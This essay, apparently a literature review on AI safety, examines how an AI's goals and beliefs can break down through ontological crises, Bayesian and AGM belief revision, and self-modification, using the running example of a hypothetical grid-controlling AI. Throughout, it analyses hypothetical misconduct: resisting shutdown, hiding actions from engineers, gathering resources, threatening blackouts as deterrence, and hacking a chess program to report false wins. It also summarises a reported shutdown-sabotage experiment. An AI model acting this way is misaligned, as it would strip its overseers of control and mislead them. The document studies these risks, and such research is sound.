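Goals that are hard to influence need not make an AI passive either. The commenter who questioned Armstrong's ranking suggested that such an AI might act for the sake of unlikely worlds in which it has more influence, or gather resources to find out whether it has any. It might also do apparently random and destructive things for a tiny advantage. In the air-molecule example, if each action could lead to any of 10²⁰ equally likely arrangements, the expected scores of two actions would typically differ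 by less than a ten-billionth. An agent that maximises expected utility acts on any difference it can find, however small, so it would cut the power to a district if that action scored highest.

Another participant imagined an AI that cares only about moving one speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet that probably doesn't exist, but that would still take over the universe in case the planet does exist.

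Someone replied that Armstrong had meant values an AI can't influence at all, and that an act that helped in one unlikely world would do harm in another. If the AI can't tell which of those worlds is real, the gains and losses may cancel out. But new information could change that, so the AI would have a reason to look for it, and research on that scale takes resources. An AI would stay passive only if it was sure that nothing it could learn would ever make a difference.

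### How an odd goal leads to harm

Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as making turbines spin at prime-numbered speeds, can give the grid AI reasons to act against its engineers. It can achieve more of this goal with more turbines, and for those it needs steel, electricity and money. The engineers would stop it if they found out, so it also has a reason to hide what it is doing and to keep them away from the off switch. These steps don't depend on prime numbers, so the same reasoning applies to paper clips, specks of dust and most other things an AI could want.

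Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. According to *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, he predicted that AIs would develop drives to gain power and resources, preserve their goals and prevent people from shutting them down. *The Shutdown Problem* quotes a shorter version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

The argument requires few assumptions about the goal. Suppose the grid AI expects to score 90 points next year if it keeps running and 20 if the engineers switch it off. It then gains by blocking the switch, as long as doing so loses it fewer than 70 points. If it expected a higher score from being off, it would try to get the engineers to press the switch. If interfering lost it no points, it would have no reason to influence the switch only when the two scores were exactly equal, and a goal damaged by accident is unlikely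 to make them equal.

However, if blocking the switch would probably fail and lead the engineers to delete the AI, the AI might do better to cooperate. A damaged goal therefore gives an AI a reason to seek power, but whether it does so depends on its abilities and on what people have done to stop it.

An AI with a damaged goal could harm people without hating them. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy writes that an AI rebelling and deciding to destroy humanity is probably the least likely way for a dangerous AI to appear.

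Experiments on shutdown can be hard to interpret. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* discusses one in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported that an AI had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The researcher Neel Nanda investigated and concluded that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do. Here too a confused system kept acting, but its behaviour doesn't show that it wanted to survive.

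### Whether the AI would notice that its goal is absurd

The main objection, which Richard Loosemore makes in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would see that its goal made no sense. He discusses a familiar story in which people tell an AI to make them happy and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure, despite their protests. Loosemore argues that such an AI would be so incoherent that the story is extremely implausible. He thinks the AI would more likely detect the incoherence and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer.

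Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, agrees that the literal story is very unlikely. He imagines programmers who train an AI on harder and harder requests. At first it stacks coloured blocks and turns off lights. Later it writes a sonnet and explains why "a spring day" wouldn't fit the metre of the first line. When the programmers ask it what they are doing, it answers that they are testing its intelligence. An AI that had understood its programmers this well throughout its training would be unlikely to misunderstand them so badly about happiness.

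The reply is that the AI need not misunderstand anyone. According to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky expects the AI to listen to the protests and know that people don't want the drip. The protests don't affect what it does, because its goal doesn't include heeding them.

If an AI finds a gap between its goal and its makers' wishes, Loosemore expects it to treat the gap as a fault in the goal, while Yudkowsky expects it to go on judging everything by the goal, including any proposal to repair the goal. The outcome depends on which part of the AI chooses its actions, so intelligence alone doesn't determine it. If the goal is a separate formula, as in de Blanc's agents, Yudkowsky's answer seems right.

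His answer also requires that a highly intelligent agent can have an odd goal. Armstrong argues for this in *General Purpose Intelligence*, where he defends a narrower version of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's final goals are independent of its level of intelligence. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible in theory (AIXI is one example) and also physically possible in our universe. This does not show that engineers are likely to build such an agent.

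Gillis (2016) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that ontological crises would eliminate most AIs with odd goals. A mind has to be open to changes in its values to survive such crises, he argues, which broadly excludes single-minded AIs such as the paperclip maximiser, a standard example of an AI that turns everything it can into paper clips. He may be right that a rigid goal would not last, but that wouldn't make the AI safe. Its values could drift away from ours as easily as towards them, and resources would help it get whatever it wanted at the time.

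Loosemore's picture fits language models better than it fits an agent whose goal is a formula. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that these models begin by learning from vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like representations, including concepts of helpfulness and harm. If a model's goals are built from the same representations as its understanding, it may be easier for the model to use one to correct errors in the other.

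An AI with odd motives might also be reliable enough to use. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, for example when someone adds a barely visible pattern to a picture. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* observes that they can still be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on, and suggests that AIs with alien motives might be similar. But it also says that if AIs are smarter than people and have strange drives, relying on them to turn down chances to gain power over us is extremely dangerous. The difference seems to be that a classifier is still useful if it mislabels one picture in a thousand, while an AI that could take over a city's grid has to refuse every time, because a single failure could do so much harm.

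### Philosophical landmines

An idea may also stop an AI's goal from working. Turchin and Denkenberger use the term "philosophical landmines", which they credit to Wei Dai, for high-level ideas that could make an AI halt, loop endlessly or become dangerous. These include ideas about what is worth doing and about what is real.

One idea that might halt an AI is that goals are arbitrary. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that you can't derive what ought to be from what is. An AI might infer that no observation could prove its goal right, and stop. Turchin and Denkenberger think this is especially likely in AIs that can modify their own goals. But an AI can accept Hume's argument and carry on, so the idea would halt only an AI that already cared about having a provable goal.

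Infinite value is a more serious difficulty, because adding or subtracting a finite amount doesn't change an infinite total. Suppose an AI wants as much happiness as possible in the whole universe, and comes to believe that the universe contains infinitely many happy people. Saving a thousand lives would leave the total the same, and so would ending a thousand lives. An AI that compares totals would be indifferent between the two, even though its goal sounds benevolent and it has made no mistake in its reasoning. Its designers could have it compare only the differences its actions make, which are finite in this example, but they would have to think of this before the AI changed its mind about the size of the universe.

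An AI could also conclude that it probably lives in a simulation, perhaps one nested inside others. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that it might try to please the owners of as many levels as possible, or try to escape. The grid AI would have more reason than most to suspect this, because its engineers had put it in a simulated world before. Once it was back in charge of the real grid, it might mistake the city for another test and treat the people in it as part of the program.

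Another landmine is an AI's doubt about its own existence. Descartes thought nobody could doubt that they exist, because doubting is a kind of thinking and a thinker has to exist. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine an AI with no inner experience that applies philosophers' arguments against such experience to itself and can't conclude, as Descartes did, that it exists. They call this a "Cartesian crisis". The crisis probably wouldn't affect the grid, because the AI can predict what a turbine will do when the computer it runs on sends a signal without settling whether that computer has experiences.

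They add that an AI's goals might contradict each other, and that mathematical limits might prevent the AI from proving important facts about its own future versions. They also cite Alan Turing's halting problem as a reason nobody could predict whether an AI will halt. But Turing showed only that no single procedure can decide this for every program, and engineers can often prove whether a particular program will halt.

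Turchin and Denkenberger don't estimate the probability of individual landmines, but they say an advanced AI is unlikely to halt. Ideas that leave an AI active seem more worrying than those that stop it, because engineers have a chance to find out why an AI halted, whereas an AI that thinks the city is a simulation goes on controlling its power supply.

### A new belief and an undamaged goal

A change in an AI's world model can also do harm while its goal stays the same. Turchin and Denkenberger give the example of a benevolent AI that starts to believe in an afterlife and decides to kill people to send them to paradise. Unlike Tegmark's AI, which lost its goal when it stopped believing in souls, this AI keeps its goal of making people happy.

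The belief needn't be strong. Suppose the AI's goal is to maximise the number of happy years people have, and a certain woman can expect 40 more. The AI assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to death leading to a million happy years in paradise. Her death then has an expected value of 100 happy years, so the AI prefers it. Turchin and Denkenberger separately list susceptibility to tiny probabilities of enormous rewards among the ways a benevolent AI could fail.

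A method like de Blanc's would not prevent this, because "happy years" keeps its meaning and the goal needs no translation. Engineers who inspected the goal would find it unchanged. They would also have to examine the AI's beliefs, or give it a goal that restricted its methods, for instance by forbidding it to kill anyone for their own good. Many people have believed in paradise without killing their neighbours, partly because they also believe that murder is wrong regardless of its consequences.

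The grid AI could make a similar mistake. It might return from the simulation with its goal intact and a firm belief that machines can run without fuel. It would then see burning gas as a waste and shut down the gas-fired power stations. The first blackout would be strong evidence that it was wrong, and it could restart the stations. The AI that believes in paradise would get no such correction, because the people it killed couldn't tell it that paradise doesn't exist.

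## Whether a general reasoner revises its beliefs gradually

The grid AI's belief in machines that run without fuel would do harm even if its goal were intact. The reply's first claim is that the AI's engineers would have time to notice such a belief forming, because a capable reasoner changes its mind in small steps. Two formal theories of belief support part of this claim.

### An old physics against a new one

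Bayesian epistemology treats belief as a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core rules. The first is that your probabilities must add up to 1, with none below zero. The second, called conditionalization, is that when you learn something, you set the probability of every possibility it rules out to zero and scale up the rest by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

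Suppose the grid AI has just entered the simulated world and compares two theories. In the old physics nothing creates energy, and in the new physics some machines do. The AI considers the old physics a million times as likely. Every evening it checks whether a sealed machine has given out more energy than it took in. The new physics predicts a surplus on 90% of evenings. The old physics predicts one on 9% of evenings, because meters sometimes fail. You can picture the AI's confidence as a million tokens on the old physics and one on the new:

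1. Of the million tokens on the old physics, 90,000 go with a surplus reading and 910,000 with no surplus. The single token on the new physics splits into 0.9 and 0.1.
2. The meter shows a surplus, so the AI throws away every token that went with no surplus.
3. That leaves 90,000 tokens against 0.9. The old physics is now only 100,000 times as likely.

Each further surplus divides the lead by ten again, while an evening without one multiplies it by about nine. If every reading shows a surplus, the AI's confidence changes like this:

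| Surplus readings so far | Probability of the new physics |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 7 | 91% |
| 8 | 99% |

Although the evidence arrives at a steady rate, an engineer who asked the AI only which theory it favoured would hear the same answer for five evenings and the opposite one on the seventh. Tracking the odds would reveal the change earlier, because they shift tenfold every evening. By the third evening, the new physics would already have gone from one chance in a million to one in a thousand.

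The calculation assumes that meter failures on different evenings are unrelated. If one broken meter could explain all the readings, the eighth would add little evidence to the first seven. A careful AI would then check a second meter before giving up a law of physics.

A single surprising result can change beliefs even faster. A physicist in early 1919 might give Einstein's general relativity a probability of 5%. She gives 1% to the possibility that the theory is false but the Sun bends starlight by the predicted amount, and 94% to the possibility that the theory is false and the Sun doesn't. Then Arthur Eddington's expeditions observe the predicted bending during the eclipse of 29 May. She sets the 94% to zero and scales up the other two probabilities so that they add up to 100%, which raises the probability of Einstein's theory from 5% to 83%.

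Conditionalization can therefore change beliefs suddenly, but it preserves the ratios between possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Einstein's theory was five times as likely as the 1% alternative before the eclipse and remained so afterwards. If the grid AI thought rain was twice as likely as snow under either theory of physics, the meter readings would not change that, even if they suddenly reversed its beliefs about energy.

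### Which beliefs go first

The other formal theory deals with beliefs that a reasoner simply holds or doesn't hold. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it is still the dominant theory in its field. To accept a new claim p, an AGM reasoner first gives up enough to stop believing not-p, then adds p and everything that follows. In symbols,

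K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p,

where K is the set of old beliefs, ÷ removes a belief and + adds one.

A reasoner that has to give up a belief can usually choose among several. Suppose the AI believes that machines need fuel and that machine 7 gets none, and then finds machine 7 still running after a day. It could give up either belief. Gärdenfors proposed that a reasoner rank its beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, a ranking he called epistemic entrenchment, and give up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains far more than a fact about one machine, so the reasoner usually keeps the law. The AI would first conclude that machine 7 was getting fuel after all, perhaps through a hidden fuel line.

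AGM gives only limited support to gradualism, because it guarantees the smallest change that fits the evidence, and that change can be very large. Adam Grove's model of revision shows how this can happen. Grove arranged possible worlds in rings around the ones that fit the reasoner's present beliefs, with the most similar worlds nearest. When new evidence rules out the worlds at the centre, the reasoner moves to the nearest ring with a world that fits. He proved that this always gives the same result as revising by entrenchment. For the grid AI, the nearest ring might contain worlds with a hidden fuel line, and the next one worlds with a hidden battery. Once the AI has dug up the floor, taken the machine apart and found neither, the nearest world left may be one with different laws.

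*Belief Revision*, a paper on the website of the philosopher John Pollock, points out that logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to reject, and that a ranking of beliefs may reflect personal preference. An AI's ranking would come from its training, and engineers couldn't infer it from a list of the AI's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how two people who share beliefs can revise them differently. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

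AGM also doesn't allow a reasoner to give up logical truths, since they are the only beliefs with the highest possible entrenchment. Quine thought even those could be revised. But AGM assumes a reasoner that uses classical logic, so it can't show that a real AI would keep using it.

One of its rules, called recovery, requires that if you give up a belief and later accept it again, you get back everything you lost with it. If the grid AI relearned the conservation of energy in the city, it would regain all its old beliefs about fuel. But recovery is the most disputed rule in the theory. Suppose you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she had a child. Under recovery, you would again believe in the son and the daughter, although your only evidence for them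 was the novel. The grid AI might likewise relearn the law and still not return to its old view of what counts as waste.

### Hypotheses the reasoner doesn't have

If the AI starts by giving the new physics one chance in 10³⁰, it needs 30 surplus readings to reach even odds, instead of the six it needed before. If it starts at zero, no number of readings is enough, because each one multiplies the odds by ten and zero times ten is zero. The AI then puts all its confidence in the best explanation it can represent, such as an increasingly elaborate fault in the meters.

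*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) discusses a gap of this kind. An AI that can't represent its own mind as part of the physical world can't consider the hypothesis that an anvil falling on its computer would stop its thinking. One commenter imagined such an AI noticing a lot of computing power nearby, reprogramming it, and destroying itself because the computer was its own.

Another commenter asked that an AI stay open to the possibility that the world isn't made of physics at all. For instance, we might live in a simulation run from a universe with completely different rules. Bensinger agreed that designers face a serious question about how much of today's science they can safely build in. Someone designing an AI around 1900 might have thought it safe to assume that everything is made of atoms. He also asked what would happen if the world were uncomputable, meaning that no program could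 calculate it, while the AI could only consider computable worlds. But he suspected that designers would have to leave out some strange hypotheses, because they would need to write each one precisely and give it a sensible starting probability. An AI that can't think about certain falsehoods may also reach the truth faster.

Bensinger's opponent preferred to let the AI consider everything and give the strange ideas low probabilities. The arithmetic favours this, since a starting probability of one in 10³⁰ delays the AI's acceptance of a true idea by 24 evenings, while a starting probability of zero rules it out permanently. Bensinger answered that perhaps nobody could formalise a general openness to new ontologies and also check that it was safe. The difficulty is different in a trained neural network, where nobody writes the list of hypotheses, so engineers can't look up whether the network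 can represent a given theory of physics.

People do seem to get beyond their first assumptions. A participant in the same discussion observed that humans start out as intuitive dualists, who think of mind and body as separate, and can still come to see the mind as part of nature. Conditionalization doesn't govern the invention of a new hypothesis, though. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a reasoner keep a "catch-all" hypothesis, which states only that none of its current theories is right. The reasoner can then give a new theory some of the catch-all's probability and leave the ratios between the old theories unchanged, but no formula determines how much to give.

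A new theory can also change a reasoner's mind without any new evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and in 1915 Einstein found that general relativity accounts for the difference. Suppose the grid AI already has a month of strange readings on file when it first thinks of the new physics. It judges that before that month it would have given the new physics odds of 1 to 1,000, and calculates that the readings are 100,000 times as likely under the new physics as under the old. If it counts the old readings, its odds shift to 100 to 1 in favour of the new physics in a single afternoon, and engineers watching only its sensor data would have no warning.

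### Scientific revolutions

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the best-known case against gradualism in science. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories, methods and model solutions. When a result doesn't fit, they blame the equipment or adjust a detail. These anomalies pile up until the field is in crisis, and a new paradigm then replaces the old one. Kuhn compared the change to seeing a drawing of a duck suddenly become a rabbit. He also argued that rival paradigms have different standards for what counts as a good explanation, so neither side can prove its case to the other by rules they both accept.

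The first half of this fits the Bayesian table well. The AI blames the meter for five evenings and then changes its mind over the next two. The claim about standards is harder to account for. Conditionalization and AGM both take the rules for weighing evidence as fixed, so neither would describe an AI whose standards changed along with its physics.

Larry Laudan replied in *Science and Values* (1984) that theories, methods and aims rarely all change together. Physicists can dispute a theory while agreeing on how to run experiments, and later change how they run experiments while keeping the theory. They can therefore judge each change by what they have kept. Davidson argued that Kuhn explained the old paradigms to modern readers in modern language, which would have been impossible if the two sides really lived in different worlds. Kuhn himself accepted that a new paradigm has to keep most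 of its predecessor's ability to solve problems.

 

Laudan's reply is convincing for science, where thousands of people give up different parts of an old view at different times. It is less reassuring for a single AI, because one round of training can change its theories, methods and aims all at once.

### Small changes in belief, large changes in action

A belief that changes gradually can still change behaviour suddenly. Dutch book arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, assume that an agent will pay up to a bet's expected value. Under that assumption, if a bet costs $50 and pays $100, someone who is 49% confident of winning will refuse it, but will take it once their confidence reaches 51%.

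Suppose the AI also runs a power grid in the simulated world. Keeping a fuelled power station in reserve costs £20,000 a night, and a blackout costs £1 million, so the reserve is worth paying for if the chance that machines need fuel is above 2%. After seven surplus readings that chance is 9%, so the AI buys fuel. After an eighth reading identical to the others, the chance is 1%, and the AI stops fuelling every reserve station. Designers could require the AI to cut its reserves in stages, but an AI that only compares expected costs has no reason to do so.

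Slow revision can also be dangerous when the AI returns from the simulation to the real city. After 30 surplus readings, again treated as independent, the odds are 10²⁴ to 1 that machines run without fuel. Suppose a blackout in the city is a million times as likely if machines need fuel. The first blackout only lowers the odds to 10¹⁸ to 1, and it takes four to reach even odds. A sensible AI would avoid this by treating the physics of the simulation and the city as separate questions, but it would have to know that it had moved.

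### Two replies to Armstrong

In 2011, a commenter replying to Armstrong's typology of ontological crises made two points that connect belief revision to goals.

If an agent's goal and its set of possible worlds are written in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. Like AIXI-atomic, it will either model new data with its old concepts or become more and more confused. In either case, its goal will still apply unchanged.

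Suppose the agent in de Blanc's corridor example can only represent corridors with four cells, but its corridor has five. It expects to walk from end to end in three steps, but needs four. It can't add a cell to its model, so it concludes that one of its steps always fails. If it wants to stand in the second cell from the left and takes two steps left from the right end, it can't tell whether it has arrived or is stuck in the third cell. It is actually in the middle cell, for which it has no concept. Its utility function still assigns a value to every state it can represent, so it never has an ontological crisis.

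The commenter, who granted that a goal written by people might no longer match reality as they had intended, is right about such agents. The point also weakens the Bayesian argument for gradualism, because an agent that only conditionalizes over a fixed list of worlds never changes its ontology, slowly or quickly. It does not apply to AIs that can form new concepts, which are the ones the reply is about.

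The commenter's second point was that values which extend well to new situations before a crisis are overwhelmingly likely to keep doing so. This argument has some merit. If the grid AI has applied "waste" sensibly to batteries, heat pumps and electric buses, all of which appeared after its training, it has probably learned more than a list of examples.

How much more likely this is depends on the cases the AI has seen. If an AI gets 1,000 new cases right, engineers can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 3 in 1,000 wrong, as long as later cases are of the same kind. A world where energy is free is a different kind of case from a new model of heat pump. The agent looking for the second cell could have succeeded in a thousand four-cell corridors without anyone learning whether it was looking for the charging socket or the door. "Overwhelmingly likely" therefore seems too strong,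 unless some of the earlier cases had already changed the AI's concepts. Engineers could arrange this by deliberately making small changes to an AI's ontology and checking its goal after each one.

### Physics students and lapsed believers

People often cite physics students as evidence that goals survive a change of ontology. The students learn that particles have no definite position until someone measures them, or that many outcomes all happen, and they still like the same music and friends.

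Wei Dai's explanation in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) makes the example less comforting. He imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. It models the world as everyday objects, and its utility function refers to those objects. A prankster upgrades its world model to modern particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the list of objects it needs as input, so it returns an error and the robot crashes.

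On Dai's account, people avoid this because they never replace their old ontology. They keep an ontology of themselves, other people and "dumb matter", and add a few rules for using physics in special circumstances. A student can use wavefunctions in an exam and still think of her friends as people, so she never has to work out which movements of particles amount to pain. Her stable goals show that a mind can learn a new physics and leave its goals in the old ontology, but not that a goal can survive translation into quantum physics. An AI that used several ontologies at once might also leave its goals in the old one.

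The usual counterexample is the loss of religious faith, which LessWrong's entry on ontological crises describes as a clear human case of one. Dai doubts that it is an ontological crisis, or at least a severe one, because an ontology of gods, self, other people and dumb matter isn't very different from the same ontology without the gods, especially when either is compared with an ontology of particles.

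A commenter answered that losing belief in God could make a huge difference to someone whose only ethical axiom was that we ought to do what God wants. Few believers are quite like that, since most sometimes break what they take to be God's commands and also care about their families for their own sake. But the commenter is right that the size of a change in ontology is a poor guide to its effect on goals. The student hardly notices replacing the basic contents of the universe, while the believer may have to rebuild a life after removing one entity, because so many other goals depended on it. For the grid AI, losing the concept of wasted energy would matter more than learning that turbines are made of strings.

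Some people recover from such a loss. Another commenter became depressed for about two weeks after giving up the idea that the universe had a meaning, and was surprised that something so trivial could cause this. The depression lifted when the commenter concluded that people care about things because of how they are built, whether or not the universe gives them a reason. People also respond differently to evidence that they are physical systems. Some deny that they are, some change their idea of free will to fit, and some decide that free will doesn't exist. Because responses vary, a designer couldn't predict from these cases what an AI would do with its goal.

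### Losing values one at a time

In *Beware Selective Nihilism* (2012), Dai describes how someone could lose their values through revisions that each seem reasonable. Many people would refuse to step into a teleporter that scanned their body, destroyed it and built a copy elsewhere, because they value physical continuity as well as the survival of their memories and character. But fundamental physics has no labels marking particles as "the same ones as before", so someone might conclude that caring about physical continuity is crazy. Dai points out that pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either, so a person who applied the argument consistently would have to stop caring about those too.

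Dai was referring to an essay by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't abandoned continuity. After concluding that it makes no sense to say individual particles persist as the same ones, he had looked for continuity in the pattern of a mind or in the way one moment causes the next. Another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, argued that what matters is whether a thing reduces to physics, even if it isn't basic. On this view, pain may well correspond to something physical, while some kinds of physical continuity may correspond to nothing. Dai answered that Yudkowsky's essay had ruled out only the kind of continuity that depends on particles keeping their identity.

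McAllister's distinction is sound, and it would keep the argument from applying to pain. But showing that a concept corresponds to nothing takes a lot of work, and a reasoner in a hurry could skip that work. Dai recommends keeping all our apparent values until we understand ontological crises better, because someone who has lived without a value for long enough may be unable to recover it.

Gradual change may not be safe, because small changes to an AI's goal can add up. If every revision keeps 99% of the previous version's goal, engineers who compare each version with the one before will see almost no difference, but only about 37% of the original goal will be left after 100 revisions. To catch this, they would need to compare each version with the original.

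### How far people are a guide

The human record probably makes ontological crises look less harmful than they are. When someone in the 2011 discussion asked why we don't see them in people, another participant answered that we do. Human minds are harder to reshape than a self-improving AI, so the effects are smaller. People also judge the change afterwards by their new values, so they tend to approve of it. An AI whose goal had changed might likewise sincerely report that the change had gone well.

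Dai also doubts that the human method would work for minds very unlike ours. Keeping everyday concepts is easy while each person has one body and one life, but much harder for a mind that has countless copies or has merged with others, because "self" and "other people" no longer have clear boundaries. An AI that runs on many computers at once could face this problem without learning any new physics.

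Language models probably resemble the physics student more than the spare-change robot. They learn from text by people who know some quantum mechanics and still write about everyday things, so they have plenty of examples of how to use both ontologies. But the student's tastes stay the same partly because a lecture can't directly change them. Training can directly change a model's, and in some experiments a small amount of further training on a narrow task has abruptly changed a model's general behavior.

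## Whether an AI changes itself only when it chooses to

Unlike a physics student, whose tastes a lecture can't change, an AI with access to its own code or weights might be able to change its goal. The reply's second claim is that an AI would do this only by choice, and that its present goal would nearly always give it a reason not to.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) considers any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Such a system can change its own software, which matters more than most actions because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm would help forever, but a change that subtly altered the goal would do harm forever, judged by the system's current goal.

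Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If a random fault or an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend its future destroying what it now wants to keep. It therefore has a reason to study any proposed change carefully and to reject one like this. Omohundro also expects such agents to write their goals down explicitly, because engineers may have left the goal buried in a complicated algorithm, where a later improvement could alter it by accident.

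He doesn't think engineers can solve the problem by forbidding self-modification. An agent that would gain from a change would try to get around a locked file. If engineers made it averse to editing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the edited version. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, he calls goal protection a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

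Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the stored copy of that goal, such as "keep the goal stored in me at zero for as long as possible", which the agent can achieve only by editing the copy. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to need. And an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, then show the change to its opponents to deter them.

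The last exception is the most worrying, because an AI's old goal could give it a good reason to adopt a worse one. The grid AI could give itself the goal of blacking out any district that tried to disconnect it, and then publish its new code. If the threat worked, the AI would never have to carry it out and could go on saving energy.

### Rewriting only after a proof

A few years earlier, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a machine that sets the strictest possible standard for changing itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after Kurt Gödel because it reasons about its own code, as Gödel's famous formulas refer to themselves. The machine runs an ordinary program for dealing with the world alongside a second program that searches for proofs. It works like this:

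1. The designers give the proof searcher axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, its utility function and whatever they know about the environment.
2. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the code and tries to prove things about them.
3. It looks for a proof of one particular claim, that making a certain rewrite now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
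4. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the searcher.

While the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for a better rewrite. It therefore can't accept a rewrite until it has proved that doing so is better than continuing to search.

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. It can also change its axioms, for example by adding theorems that follow from them. It is nearly the opposite of the AI on the logic route, because it would need a proof in its present logic before it could adopt another logic.

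Schmidhuber acknowledges that the design has limits. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot make some changes that would help. It also misses improvements whose proofs would take too long to find.

The assumption that the axioms are consistent is more of a problem for an AI that enters a world with different laws. The machine accepts what it reads from its own memory, including sensor data, as a theorem that needs no further proof. Suppose its designers included an axiom that the meter on a sealed machine never shows an energy surplus, but in the simulated world the meter shows one. The machine's theorems now contradict each other, and in classical logic anything can be proved from a contradiction, as it could from the two reports about breaker 12. The machine could prove that any rewrite would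 help, including one that erased its goal. The designers could avoid this by making the axiom probabilistic, so that a surplus was unlikely but possible.

### Judging a change by the old goal or the new one

Suppose the grid AI discovers a command that would let it replace its goal with keeping the control-room clock accurate. If it keeps its present goal of saving energy, it expects to score 10 on that goal next year. If it switches, it will neglect the grid and score 3 on its present goal, but it will keep the clock perfectly and score 100 on the new one.

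Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that its decision depends on how it calculates the value of a change. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it judges the future | Staying | Changing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 10 | 100 | Changes |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will act as it does now | 10 | 10 | Could do either |
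| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how it will act after the change | 10 | 3 | Stays |

The hedonistic agent compares two scores that have no common unit. Points for an accurate clock aren't worth any particular number of points for saved energy, and multiplying all the clock scores by ten would make the agent favor the new goal even more. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is optimal for such an agent to adopt a goal that gives every situation the top score.

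In one thought experiment, a chess-playing AI finds a bug in the program through which it enters its moves. By typing a command instead of a move, it can set its utility, the score it tries to maximize, to 1 whatever happens. If it does, it no longer has any reason to play chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its perfect score, so it tries to stop anyone from restoring the old goal. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. The same problem could affect reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, if their designers overlook self-modification.

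The ignorant agent might change itself by accident. Its model of the world leaves out the agent itself, so it can't predict that replacing its goal or damaging its own computer would make any difference.

The realistic agent protects its goal, as Omohundro predicted. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first version chooses perfectly by its original goal, every later version will too. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. So the claim that an AI would protect its goal holds provided the AI foresees how a change would affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal.

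The proof covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess AI wouldn't set its utility to 1, but it might still hack the chess program to report wins that never happened.

### How small errors can grow

No real AI chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when an agent makes small mistakes.

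Their agent gets between 0 and 1 point at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The most the agent can expect is 1/(1 − γ) points, or 10 if γ is 0.9. Its plan can fall short of the best plan by a small amount, ε. With γ at 0.9, an ε of 0.01 would be a thousandth of the maximum.

If the agent can rewrite itself, the value it loses from step t onwards, measured from that step, can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to the maximum:

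| Step | Largest possible loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent counts a point earned at step 67 as about a thousandth of a point. If a rewrite ruined everything from step 67 onwards, the agent at step 1 would therefore count the loss as just under 0.01 points, which is within its margin of error, while anyone who still cared about the original goal at step 67 would have lost everything.

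Rare events can have the same effect. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 of a certain kind of storm at the first step. The grid AI rewrites itself so that it will run the grid perfectly if the storm doesn't come, and as badly as possible forever if it does. The storm would cost it 9 points, so the expected loss is only 0.009, again within the margin. (The printed example in the paper attaches the bad behaviour to the likely event, but the argument only works with the unlikely one.)

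Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, being able to modify itself doesn't change the worst it can do. It still does what is best by a nearly correct standard. For example, if its goal is never wrong by more than 0.01 points per step, it loses at most 0.2 points out of 10.

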